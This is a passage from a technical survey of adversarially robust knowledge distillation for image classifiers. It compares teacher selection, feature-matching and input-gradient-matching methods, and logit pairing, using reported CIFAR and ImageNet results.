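| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% |
| Average | 40.68% | 50.59% |

The worst method with the high-entropy teacher beats the best method with the low-entropy teacher by almost five points. The choice of teacher made about twice as much difference here as the choice of loss, although most papers on adversarial distillation propose a new loss.

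These results are from the end of training, and early stopping would recover part of the loss. By then, accuracy under PGD had fallen from its peak by an average of 7.23 points for students of the low-entropy teacher and 0.53 points for the other students. The gap between the two groups was therefore about 5.8 points at the peak, compared with 12.5 at the end. Overfitting after the peak accounts for roughly half of the final gap.

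Changing the attack budget gives further evidence. Lee and Chung trained and tested ResNet-18 students at five budgets, finding the unlearnable images again for each one:

| Budget | Unlearnable images | Robust accuracy, WideResNet-34-10 teacher | Robust accuracy, WideResNet-28-10 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 79.46% |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 65.47% |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 52.34% |
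| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 41.85% |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 35.31% |

When almost no images are unlearnable, the confident teacher does almost no harm. A small perturbation budget also makes the whole task easier, so this result does not isolate the effect of unlearnable images. But if the teacher's size alone explained the harm, we would not expect it to nearly disappear.

### Choosing a teacher

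The unlearnable-entropy criterion turns this into a practical rule. Training 60 models to choose one teacher would be absurd, so Lee and Chung use a single reference model:

1. Train the student's architecture with plain adversarial training and keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy.
2. Attack it on the training images and collect the ones it misclassifies.
3. Run each candidate teacher on these attacked images and average the entropy of its predictions.
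4. Choose the teacher with the highest average.

Across 19 RobustBench models, the teacher's uncertainty on the selected images had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy, whether the reference model was trained with plain adversarial training or TRADES. The teacher's own clean or robust accuracy predicted the student's robust accuracy poorly.

The rule only makes sense for a shortlist of good models. A network that gives every class 10% for every image has the highest possible entropy but would teach the student nothing. The rule doesn't check whether the teacher is more robust than the student could become by itself, as all of Lee and Chung's candidates were, or whether it is confident on the learnable images, as the good teacher is in the theorem.

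### Where the explanation is incomplete

The evidence that overconfident soft labels cause harm is good, particularly the experiment that sharpened a single teacher's predictions. The theory's explanation for the harm is less secure. It assumes that the student cannot use $\mathbf{v}$, whereas a real network has no fixed list of features it cannot use. The theorem also covers at most on the order of $\log d$ unlearnable images, while for a ResNet-18 they make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. Finally, the attack can change only the signal patch during training but can change the whole input at test time. The student therefore never trains against the kind of change that later defeats it, whereas PGD on real images would provide at least some of that training.

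A mismatch between architectures also cannot explain every failure, because the ResNet-18 teacher and the overfitted copy in the self-distillation experiment are both poor teachers despite having the same architecture as their students. The overfitted copy is probably confident because it has memorised the difficult images, which the theorem's bad teacher does not do. Confidence could still be the common factor, but it would have a different source. Lee and Chung also do not explain why some highly robust models become so confident and others don't.

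Both papers study soft labels, which can express uncertainty about an image by spreading the probability over several classes. The good teacher's advantage depends on this. A feature vector has no obvious way to do the same, since the target for an unlearnable image is as definite as for any other. Feature alignment might therefore push a student to memorise noise even when the teacher's predictions are uncertain, or a trained projection might give the student enough freedom to avoid it. Neither paper tests these possibilities.

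## Matching a robust teacher's hidden features and input gradients

When a teacher is almost certain about every image, its soft labels carry little information beyond the class label. Its penultimate-layer features (512 numbers per image in a ResNet-18) still differ between two cat images that both receive a 99% prediction. Vaishnavi and colleagues therefore expected features to transfer more than soft labels do. A student can also be trained to match the teacher's input gradients, which attackers use because they show how the teacher's loss would respond to a small change in each pixel.

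A student that doesn't train on attacked images has to get all of its robustness from matching the teacher's hidden features or input gradients. Adversarial training on attacked images already provides most of a student's robustness, so the teacher can only add to it.

### A dataset without fragile patterns

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues divided the features that predict an image's class into robust and non-robust ones, using "features" to mean patterns in the data rather than activations. A small perturbation within the attacker's budget can reverse a non-robust feature but not a robust one. Ordinary training uses both kinds because both reduce the loss. On this view, adversarial training works by making the network rely on robust features, so ordinary training on images with the non-robust features removed should also produce a robust network.

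They built such a dataset with an adversarially trained network, whose penultimate features are $g(x)$:

1. For each training image $x$, take another training image at random, whatever its class, as the starting point $x_r$.
2. Adjust the pixels of $x_r$ by gradient descent to minimise $\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$.
3. Give the result the label of $x$.
4. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way.

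Because the starting image is random, any non-robust patterns left over from it are unrelated to the new label, so learning them does not help the new network predict that label.

When Vaishnavi and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 reached 21.8% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 0% after training on the original images. At a budget of 1.0, the one used to train the robust network, robust accuracy was only 1.10% with a VGG-11 (an older convolutional design) as the robust network. Making the dataset also took about six hours, because each image needs 1,000 steps of gradient descent. They attribute the low robust accuracy to non-robust patterns that the procedure leaves in the images. The new network is also trained only on images and labels, so nothing keeps its features close to those of the robust network.

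### Robust representation matching

Robust representation matching (RRM) adds that constraint directly. The student trains on the original, clean images and minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, S(x)\big) + d\big(g_S(x),\, g_T(x)\big)$$

where $g_S$ and $g_T$ are the penultimate features of student and teacher. The distance $d$ is a cosine loss on CIFAR-10 and Euclidean on larger images. The weight $\lambda$ is on the label term here, and it is tiny: on CIFAR-10, 0.005 for the ℓ∞ experiments and 0.00005 for the ℓ2 ones. It cannot be zero, because the feature term doesn't reach the last layer, which would then never learn. Each update needs one forward pass through the frozen teacher on top of ordinary training, and no attack.

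When the two feature vectors differ in length, Vaishnavi and colleagues insert a fully connected layer into the network with the longer one. For example, this layer reduces a ResNet-50 student's 2,048 features to 512. It stays in the finished classifier and feeds the last layer, so RRM avoids a weakness of projections used only during training, which can leave differences in the student's features unpenalised.

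| Training of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 | Minutes | Clean, ℓ∞ model | Robust, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Clean, ℓ2 model | Robust, ℓ2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1,808 | 85.50% | 48.38% | 82.97% | 48.49% |
| Adversarial training, faster schedule | 193 | 83.73% | 50.47% | – | – |
| RRM, VGG-11 teacher | 30 | 76.17% | 49.30% | 78.53% | 47.24% |
| RRM, ResNet-18 teacher | 32 | 80.32% | 48.67% | 80.80% | 46.18% |
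| Robust dataset, VGG-11 | – | – | – | 74.61% | 1.10% |

(The times are for the ℓ∞ models and leave out the training of the teacher.)

RRM comes within about two points of adversarial training at the ℓ2 budget, though its student never trains on attacked images. Clean distillation of soft labels did far worse in the same test, so the features transfer something that the predictions do not. The faster schedule for adversarial training gives a better network on both measures, but takes six times as long as RRM, or 2.7 times as long if RRM's time includes training the teacher.

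The loss of robustness is much larger on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones. With an AlexNet teacher and an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, an RRM ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 67.90%, compared with 84.36% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was seven points lower. A VGG-16 student had a robust accuracy of 73.30%, compared with 80.91% for adversarial training. Both students were less robust than an adversarially trained AlexNet, a much older and simpler network, which scored 75.24%. Training the ResNet-50 took 14 hours with RRM and 254 hours with adversarial training.

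All of these robust accuracies come from AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss, which is only one of AutoAttack's four components. Results for another method that trains on clean images suggest that adding the other three could noticeably change these accuracies.

### MixACM: channel maps on mixed images

Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *MixACM*, also train the student without attacks, but match features after every block of layers. They keep only each channel's largest activation across the image and scale the resulting vector, called an activated channel map, to length one. The loss is the squared Euclidean distance between the student's and teacher's vectors, summed over the blocks. Unlike an attention map, the activated channel map preserves the identity of the channels but not position. They chose it because earlier work found that adversarial examples activate channels that clean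 images of the same class rarely use, and that adversarial training suppresses this.

The other ingredient is mixup, which blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x = \rho x_i + (1-\rho)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \rho y_i + (1-\rho)y_j$$

If $\rho$ is 0.7, a picture that is 70% cat and 30% truck is labeled in the same proportions. The full loss combines the mixed labels, the teacher's soft labels and the channel maps.

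Awais and colleagues justify the design with two theorems. The first bounds the student's error under attack on new images:

$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; 2\tilde{\mathcal L} + \frac{8}{\gamma}\tilde{\mathcal L}_{\text{dis}} + \text{terms for model complexity and sample size}$$

$\tilde{\mathcal L}$ is the student's training loss under attack, and $\gamma$ is the softmax temperature. $\tilde{\mathcal L}_{\text{dis}}$ is the largest distance within the budget between the student's output and that of the best classifier built on the teacher's features, averaged over the training images. Both terms still require a search for the worst perturbation. The second theorem removes this search by bounding the loss under attack from above by the loss on mixed images:

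$$\tilde{\mathcal L}(\text{labels}) + \alpha\,\tilde{\mathcal L}(\text{teacher's outputs}) \;\le\; \mathcal L_{\text{mix}}(\text{labels}) + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{mix}}(\text{teacher's outputs})$$

The second theorem holds for two classes and for a fully connected network whose teacher has the same structure, under further assumptions. It also concerns the teacher's outputs and does not mention channel maps, although the ablation shows that the channel maps are indispensable:

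| Loss terms for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Robust (100-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels only | 89.38% | 0.21% |
| Channel maps only | 92.87% | 48.38% |
| Channel maps and soft labels | 91.17% | 49.53% |
| Channel maps and mixup | 92.50% | 52.29% |
| All three | 90.76% | 56.65% |

This comparison separates the effects of features and soft labels more clearly than any other in these studies. Adding channel maps to soft labels raises robust accuracy by 49 points, while adding soft labels to channel maps raises it by one. The theorems are better read as motivation for mixup, which adds seven points to the combination of the two.

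The full method never trains the network on attacked images, yet the network scored 53.93% under AutoAttack, slightly above the 53.08% of a TRADES network with the same architecture, and beat that network's clean accuracy by almost six points.

The results for the smaller WideResNet-16-10 are less encouraging. On CIFAR-100, the MixACM student scored 27.96% under AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss, 3.3 points more than adversarial training. Under the full AutoAttack, it scored 22.02%, compared with 21.94% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the two were level under AutoPGD, but MixACM was 0.9 points behind under AutoAttack. AutoPGD therefore overestimated robustness more for a student that had copied features on clean images than for an adversarially trained one. If RRM students behave in the same way, their deficit at the ℓ2 budget is larger than two points.

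### Adding features to adversarial training

Guided adversarial contrastive distillation is an early method that uses attacked images. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Distillation With Guided Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, take the penultimate features of both networks, transform them to the same size and apply a contrastive loss. With $t$ for the teacher's features and $s$ for the student's, training maximises

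$$w\Big[\log h(t, s^+) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\big(1 - h(t, s_i^-)\big)\Big]$$

The function $h$ converts the similarity of two feature vectors into an estimated probability that they come from the same image. The student's features $s^+$ come from the same image as $t$, while the $k = 16{,}384$ vectors $s_i^-$ come from images of other classes. An attack perturbs the matching images to maximise the distortion of their features, without using the label. The weight $w$ is the probability that the teacher gives to the true class, so images that the teacher misclassifies get little weight.

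With a ResNet-18 as both teacher and student, this stage alone gave a robust accuracy of 42.12% under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.21% for ARD (adversarially robust distillation). ARD trains the student to copy the teacher's soft labels under attack. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned the whole network with adversarial training, and robust accuracy rose to 52.75%. With a WideResNet student, the fine-tuned network reached 55.19%, compared with 50.16% for ARD.

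Weighting by the teacher's confidence accounts for part of that five-point lead. Without it, Bai and colleagues' method scored 54.23%, still four points ahead of ARD. When they added the same weighting to ARD, its robust accuracy also rose to 54.23%, one point behind the weighted contrastive method. They did not run AutoAttack.

ARDIR, proposed in 2022, is simpler. It uses the teacher's internal representation as a target in adversarial training, in addition to the teacher's output.

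### Information bottleneck distillation

The information bottleneck is a principle for learning a compressed representation $Z$ of an input $X$ that keeps what is relevant to the label $Y$:

$$\max\; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is hard to compute for a deep network, so Huafeng Kuang and colleagues replaced both terms with distillation losses in 2023. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, restate the loss, which in simplified notation is

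$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y_T, S(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y_T, S(x')\big) + \beta\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,\big\|t_i(x') - s_j(x')\big\|^2$$

The teacher's soft labels $y_T$ stand in for relevance, and the feature distance stands in for compression. The feature distance is a loose substitute, because copying a teacher's features compresses the student only as far as those features are compressed. Both networks receive the attacked image $x'$. The sum compares each chosen teacher layer $i$ with each chosen student layer $j$, after transforming them to a common shape. A small attention module learns the weights $a_{ij}$.

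In Takahashi and colleagues' rerun of the method on CIFAR-10, these weights all converged to the same value within about a dozen epochs. Removing the attention module changed AutoAttack accuracy from 51.81% to 51.93%. When they stopped applying weight decay to the module and also doubled the number of attack steps in training, the weights concentrated on a few pairs of layers, but accuracy was still 51.78%. The learned pairing of layers therefore adds no measurable robustness.

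None of these runs isolates what the feature term adds to the soft labels. The nearest comparison is with RSLAD, which copies only a robust teacher's soft labels. Its listed scores are 51.49% on CIFAR-10 and 28.39% on CIFAR-100, compared with 51.78% and 29.04% for information bottleneck distillation. These differences of 0.29 and 0.65 points are close to the noise in such tests, and the two methods differ in more than the feature term.

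Takahashi and colleagues contribute a second, ordinarily trained teacher, whose soft labels supervise the student on clean images. In one version, double distillation, the student copies features only from the robust teacher, while in the other, joint distillation, it also copies the ordinary teacher's features on clean images.

| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 student | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Robust teacher only | 83.25% | 51.81% |
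| Double distillation | 84.08% | 51.69% |
| Joint distillation | 84.02% | 51.89% |

The ordinary teacher's soft labels raise clean accuracy by 0.8 points without reducing robustness. Its features make no clear difference to either score. On CIFAR-100, joint distillation from both teachers raises clean accuracy by 1.2 points but lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.25 points. Either version takes about one and a half times as long to train.

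### Matching the statistics of a batch

The methods so far compare features one image at a time. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues compare how features vary together over a batch in *Adversarially Robust Distillation by Reducing the Student-Teacher Variance Gap* (ECCV 2024). Their method, STARSHIP, attaches a projection to each network, concatenates the clean and attacked features of each image, and computes one covariance matrix for the teacher and one for the student. Each entry is the average product of two features' deviations from their means. Training reduces the distance between the two matrices.

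Suppose there is one feature and a batch of two images. The teacher's values are 1 and −1 for the clean images, and 0.5 and −0.5 after the attack.

| Student's clean values | Student's attacked values | Clean–clean | Clean–attacked | Attacked–attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 (same as teacher) | 0.5, −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1, −1 | −0.5, 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

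The second student swaps the two images' features without penalty, so matching the covariance doesn't ensure that any single image has the right features. In the third student, the attack reverses the feature's sign, which shows up in the clean–attacked entry. The loss therefore allows the student to arrange its features differently from the teacher, but penalises it for responding differently to attacks. A term that matches predictions image by image adds the missing constraint on individual images.

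The first of the method's two remaining terms matches the similarities between predictions for every pair of images in the batch. The second pulls the student's statistics for attacked images towards its statistics for clean ones.

The motivation for this approach is a graph in which robust accuracy falls almost linearly as the gap between the variance of attacked and clean features widens. However, each point represents a different attack budget. A stronger attack would both lower accuracy and move the features further in nearly any network, so the graph is weak evidence that the variance gap causes the errors.

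The ablation is better evidence. With a WideResNet-28-10 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, prediction matching alone scored 51.27% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 27.23% on CIFAR-100. Adding covariance alignment raised these to 52.43% and 28.60%, and the full method reached 53.78% and 29.30%. The gain of 1.2 to 1.4 points from covariance alignment is modest but larger than the noise, and the baseline student already trains on attacks and soft labels.

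The choice of distance measure between the matrices mattered just as much. The full method scored 52.10% on CIFAR-10 with the plain Frobenius norm, which sums the squared differences of the entries, and 53.78% with a measure that reduces the influence of the few directions in which the features vary most. Dong and colleagues suggest that a plain norm lets the student match those dominant directions and neglect the rest.

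### Aligning the regions behind a decision

Yin, Xiao and colleagues, in *Adversarial Distillation Based on Slack Matching and Attribution Region Alignment*, match a different summary. A class activation map adds up the channels of the last feature map, each multiplied by the weight that the classification layer gives it:

$$M(x) = \sum_k w_k A_k(x)$$

Here $A_k$ is the $k$-th channel, a grid of activations, and $w_k$ is its weight. The resulting map shows which parts of the image support the class. Yin and colleagues found that, on attacked images, students trained with earlier distillation methods often relied on different regions from their teachers. They therefore penalise the mean squared difference between the teacher's and student's maps on both clean and attacked images, and include the same difference in the attack's objective.

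In a network that averages each channel before its last layer, the average of $M$ over all positions is the class logit, apart from a constant. Matching the maps therefore matches both the logit and the location of the evidence for it. For example, in a map with only two positions, values of 4 and 0 give the same logit as 0 and 4, but the maps differ. Because the map uses the classifier's own weights, any feature change that alters the logit also alters the map, whereas a loss that uses a trained projection can miss such a change.

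Yin and colleagues also replace the KL divergence with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the classes. For example, predictions of 60%, 35% and 5% for three classes agree perfectly with predictions of 99%, 0.9% and 0.1%. The student therefore doesn't have to copy an overconfident teacher's exact probabilities.

The methods differ mainly in what they compare:

| Method | Layer | Distance | Student's image | Teacher's image |
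|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Penultimate | Cosine or Euclidean | Clean | Clean |
| MixACM | End of every block | Squared Euclidean, on channel maxima | Mixed | Mixed |
| Information bottleneck distillation | Several, all pairs | Weighted squared Euclidean | Attacked | Attacked |
| STARSHIP | Projection of the final features | Between covariance matrices | Clean and attacked | Clean and attacked |
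| Attribution-region alignment | Last feature map | Mean squared | Clean and attacked | Clean and attacked |

### Why input gradients describe a neighbourhood

Matching input gradients as well as outputs gives the student the same value and slope as the teacher at each training image. If both networks were linear within the attack budget around that image, they would then give the same outputs for every perturbation within the budget, and the student would be as robust as the teacher there. How well gradient matching can work therefore depends on how close to linear the networks are.

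In 2020, Alvin Chan, Yi Tay and Yew-Soon Ong transferred robustness from one dataset to another with a method called input gradient adversarial matching (IGAM). They fine-tuned a robust teacher on the new dataset and trained a discriminator network to distinguish the student's input gradients from the teacher's. The student learned to produce input gradients that the discriminator couldn't tell from the teacher's.

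Awais and colleagues list IGAM's results for a robust ImageNet teacher and a CIFAR-100 student. Under a single-step attack, IGAM reached 34.31% accuracy and adversarial training 29.10%. Under 20-step PGD, adversarial training did better, with 23.50% to IGAM's 21.74%. The single-step attack uses only the gradient at the clean image, which IGAM controls, while 20-step PGD also uses gradients at points farther from that image.

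### KDIGA and its guarantee

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, match the gradients directly. Their method, knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment (KDIGA), adds one term to ordinary distillation on clean images:

$$\lambda_{\text{IGA}}\,\big\|\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}\big(y, S(x)\big) - \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}\big(y, T(x)\big)\big\|_2$$

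They prove that if no perturbation up to a given size changes the teacher's prediction, none changes the student's either. The proof assumes that the student's distillation loss is exactly zero on all the data and that both networks are linear throughout the region in which the teacher is robust.

The first assumption can't hold exactly, because the loss includes the cross-entropy with the label, which is positive for any finite logits. Also, with more than two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of all the logits, so matching it doesn't ensure that the individual logit gradients match.

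A second result needs neither assumption. Let $\gamma$ be a network's departure from linearity, the largest value within the budget of

$$\big|\mathrm{CE}(x+\delta) - \mathrm{CE}(x) - \delta\cdot\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x)\big|$$

Replacing each loss at $x+\delta$ with its linear approximation then gives

$$\big|\mathrm{CE}_S(x+\delta) - \mathrm{CE}_T(x+\delta)\big| \le \gamma_S + \gamma_T + \mathrm{CE}_S(x) + \mathrm{CE}_T(x) + \varepsilon\,\big\|\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}_S(x) - \nabla_x\mathrm{CE}_T(x)\big\|$$

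The student's loss under attack can exceed the teacher's only through curvature, errors on the clean image or a difference in gradients. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Shao and colleagues measured a $\gamma_S$ of 21.7 for a MobileNetV2 with ordinary training, 10.3 after distillation, 4.9 after KDIGA and 3.0 after ARD. These values follow the order of the networks' robustness. But the bound is still too loose to be a useful guarantee, because an extra loss of 4.9 is enough to reduce the probability of the true class from 50% to 0.4%.

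On CIFAR-10, KDIGA raised the MobileNetV2's robust accuracy under PGD from 5.97% to 17.81%, with a clean accuracy of 93.03%. ARD scored 20.73%, and combining it with KDIGA gave 25.85% or 27.50%, depending on which images the gradient term used. However, Shao and colleagues gave the true labels half the weight in all of these runs, which severely weakens ARD. With no weight on the labels, ARD gave a MobileNetV2 student about 50% robust accuracy. Matching gradients at clean images improves on clean distillation but does not replace training on attacks.

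On ImageNet, Shao and colleagues tested very small perturbation budgets under AutoAttack. The largest was 0.01 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, about two thirds of the usual 4/255.

| Network | Clean | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 (teacher) | 63.1% | 47.5% | 42.5% | 35.0% | 30.0% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 68.7% | 14.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, KDIGA, robust ResNet-50 teacher | 54.2% | 45.9% | 31.9% | 19.1% | 3.9% |
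| ResNet-18, KDIGA, ordinary DeiT-S teacher | 63.6% | 50.0% | 23.7% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| Pretrained ViT-S, ordinary training | 77.6% | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Pretrained ViT-S, KDIGA, robust ResNet-50 teacher | 77.7% | 65.3% | 32.6% | 13.4% | 1.1% |

The exact values warrant some caution because the robust teacher loses 15.6 points at the smallest budget, compared with only 1.2 under PGD, and the ViT-S's 65.3% is identical to its PGD score. Still, the students clearly approach their robust teacher at tiny budgets and have almost no accuracy left at 0.01, as expected if the linear approximation breaks down with distance.

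The teacher DeiT-S, a small vision transformer with ordinary training, has almost no robustness itself (0.4% at the smallest budget), but its student scores 50.0% at that budget, more than the student of the robust ResNet-50. That robustness cannot have come from the teacher. The gradient term probably acts partly as a general smoother that shrinks the student's gradients, and the robust teacher makes a difference only at larger budgets. Fine-tuning the pretrained ViT-S with KDIGA had the advantage of leaving its clean accuracy intact.

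### Matching gradients without computing them

Matching gradients directly takes a lot of computation. Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, also found it ineffective in adversarial distillation. Their indirect gradient distillation module (IGDM) compares differences between outputs instead. With $\delta$ for the perturbation that the attack has already found, it adds the loss

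$$D\big(S(x+\delta) - S(x-\delta),\;\; T(x+\delta) - T(x-\delta)\big)$$

For a nearly linear network, $f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta$ and $f(x-\delta) \approx f(x) - J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ contains the gradient of every output. Subtracting gives

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x-\delta) \approx 2J\delta$$

The loss therefore compares the two networks' slopes in the direction of the attack. As $\delta$ changes during training, the loss compares slopes in many directions. Unlike KDIGA, which compares a single weighted sum of the class responses, it compares the response of every class.

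Taking the difference between the two sides of the image also makes the approximation more accurate than expected from the linear argument. For example, $f(x) = 3x + x^2$ has a slope of 3 at $x = 0$. With $\delta = 0.5$, the outputs on the two sides are 1.75 and −1.25. Their difference is 3, and dividing it by $2\delta = 1$ gives the exact slope because the squared term is the same on both sides and cancels. A one-sided difference, $f(0.5) - f(0) = 1.75$, would overestimate the slope as 3.5.

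Lee and colleagues checked linearity by adding random noise of up to 8/255 to CIFAR-100 images. For three robust teachers, the linear approximation missed only 1.2% to 1.6% of the output. This error stayed small throughout adversarial training and distillation but kept growing in ordinary training, which explains why the method suits adversarial training in particular. Random noise is a mild test, though, because attacks search for the directions in which the network's output changes most.

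IGDM is an extra term for existing methods, so comparing each method with and without it isolates the contribution of the gradients:

| ResNet-18 student, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with IGDM | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 with IGDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 49.49% | 50.20% | 24.77% | 28.79% |
| RSLAD | 52.13% | 53.10% | 26.76% | 29.78% |
| AdaAD | 52.79% | 54.02% | 28.06% | 30.32% |
| Adversarial training | 41.12% | 49.63% | 18.86% | 29.16% |

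In the first three rows, IGDM adds about one point on CIFAR-10 and two to four on CIFAR-100, among the largest gains that any added term has produced under AutoAttack. The last row is less informative because adding IGDM there also introduces a teacher, and because the baseline of 41.12% is five to seven points below what other papers report for a ResNet-18.

The students' gradients moved closer to the teacher's. On CIFAR-100, the average cosine similarity between the two rose from 0.44 to 0.57 for ARD and from 0.57 to 0.64 for AdaAD. But when Lee and colleagues shifted part of AdaAD's loss from the attacked image to the clean one, so that the student had to match the teacher's outputs on both, robust accuracy and gradient similarity generally fell.

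IGDM can also reduce AdaAD's training time. AdaAD normally runs the teacher at every step of the attack, which took 10.6 minutes per pass over CIFAR-100. Attacking the student alone cut this to 2.3 minutes but lowered robust accuracy from 28.06% to 25.62%. With IGDM, the student-only attack gave 29.34% in 3.4 minutes. However, Lee and Chung's results show that IGDM does not solve the problem of overconfident teachers.

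### Which layer, and between which architectures

An input gradient has the shape of the image in every network, so gradient matching needs no choice of layer and no projection. Feature matching needs both. Awais and colleagues tested the choice of layer on CIFAR-10 by applying MixACM to one part of the network at a time:

| Blocks matched | Clean | Robust (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 86.00% | 0.31% |
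| Low | 86.36% | 17.24% |
| Middle | 88.30% | 39.37% |
| High | 91.18% | 33.13% |
| Middle and high | 90.69% | 52.79% |
| All | 90.76% | 56.65% |

Middle features matter most for robustness and high ones for clean accuracy, but using any single block works much less well than using all of them together. In clean distillation with attention maps, the choice of layer had hardly mattered. It also seems to matter little once the student trains on attacked images. In information bottleneck distillation, learned weights gave the same robustness whether they were spread evenly or concentrated on a few pairs. This is likely because the student no longer depends on features alone for its robustness.

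Methods that use only clean images have serious trouble with small students. With a robust ResNet-50 as the RRM teacher and an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, a ResNet-50 student reached 47.54%, a ResNet-18 40.56%, a VGG-19 28.03% and a VGG-11 23.74%. Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that simpler networks can't compute the features of complex ones, though the two VGG students also belong to a different family from the teacher. On Restricted ImageNet, an AlexNet student of a ResNet-50 scored 51.72%, 23.5 points below an adversarially trained AlexNet.

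MixACM fails in the same way. A WideResNet-16-5 student with about an eighth of its teacher's parameters scored 36.95% under PGD, compared with 48.11% for adversarial training. A tiny WideResNet-10-1 scored 1.15%, compared with 38.85% for adversarial training, although clean accuracy was almost the same for both. These methods are unsuitable for strong compression, the usual purpose of distillation. They work better when the student is larger than the teacher. A MixACM student five times the size of its teacher reached 58.36%.

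The way MixACM handles networks of different widths may cause part of the difficulty. It shortens the longer vector of channel maxima by pooling neighbouring entries, but the order of channels in a network is arbitrary, so neighbouring entries have no particular relation to each other. The pooling did little harm when only the width changed. A student with half as many channels as its teacher still scored a point more than adversarial training.

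Small students, and students whose architecture differs from the teacher's, do better when they train on attacked images. In Takahashi and colleagues' tests, a student with one million parameters trained by information bottleneck distillation reached 44.29% under AutoAttack. Its teacher was 46 times as large. Dong and colleagues distilled a robust vision transformer, which scored 49.66%, into a ResNet-18 that reached 52.07%. RSLAD, which uses only soft labels, reached 49.74% with the same teacher. Covariance alignment does not require the student to reproduce the transformer's features image by image, which may help when the two networks process images so differently.

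When the student is a small transformer, matching a late layer of the teacher can work worse than matching no layer at all. *Distillation Dynamics* (AAAI 2026) attributes this to large vision transformers spreading information over many channels in their last layers, which a narrower student cannot reproduce. The finding concerns ordinary accuracy, and robust features may be easier to copy. It is still a reason to test matching an earlier layer, or using soft labels alone, before aligning a small transformer's penultimate features.

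## Self-supervised alignment of clean and attacked images

Alignment needs no teacher and, in principle, no labels if the target is the network's own response to the clean image. TRADES aligns predicted probabilities this way, and Xu and colleagues use a version of the idea in object detectors. Other methods align logits or hidden features, or add a task that needs no labels.

The best-known early version, adversarial logit pairing, appeared in March 2018 with a sevenfold gain on ImageNet. By July, a stronger attack had reduced the released model's accuracy to almost zero.

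### Adversarial logit pairing

In adversarial training, a cat and its attacked version have the same label, but so does every other cat. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, wanted the network to learn that the two versions of one image are more alike than two different cats. They added a penalty to the adversarial training loss $J$:

$$J + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\big(z(x_i),\, z(x_i')\big)$$

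Here $z$ is the vector of logits, $d$ is an ℓ2 loss and $m$ is the number of images in the batch. $J$ is the cross-entropy on a mixture of clean and attacked images.

The ImageNet tests used targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong class, with a budget of 16/255, four times the usual one. Accuracy under attack was 3.9% with adversarial training alone and 27.9% with pairing. None of the attacks ran for more than ten steps.

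Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD on the released model for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack made the model predict the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of the images. Pairing sometimes made the loss surface around test images bumpier than an undefended network's, so PGD needed more steps but still succeeded.

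Kannan and colleagues replied that the 27.9% came from other models, which they had not released. The released one was also an odd test case. According to Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, its cross-entropy term used only clean images, while Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended pairing together with adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues therefore trained networks with and without pairing, searched for the most damaging PGD step size and restarted the attack 100 times, again at 16/255:

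| Dataset | Attacked share of training images | Clean, without → with pairing | Robust, without → with pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Half | 73.8% → 70.4% | 7.3% → 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | All | 65.7% → 65.7% | 6.7% → 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Half | 46.3% → 45.2% | 9.4% → 13.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | All | 41.2% → 37.0% | 16.3% → 16.5% |

Pairing adds three or four points when half the training images are clean, but no measurable gain when all of them are attacked. The standard error with 1,000 test images is about one point, so smaller gains can't be detected reliably. Pairing may simply make up for some of the attacked images that the half-and-half mixture leaves out.

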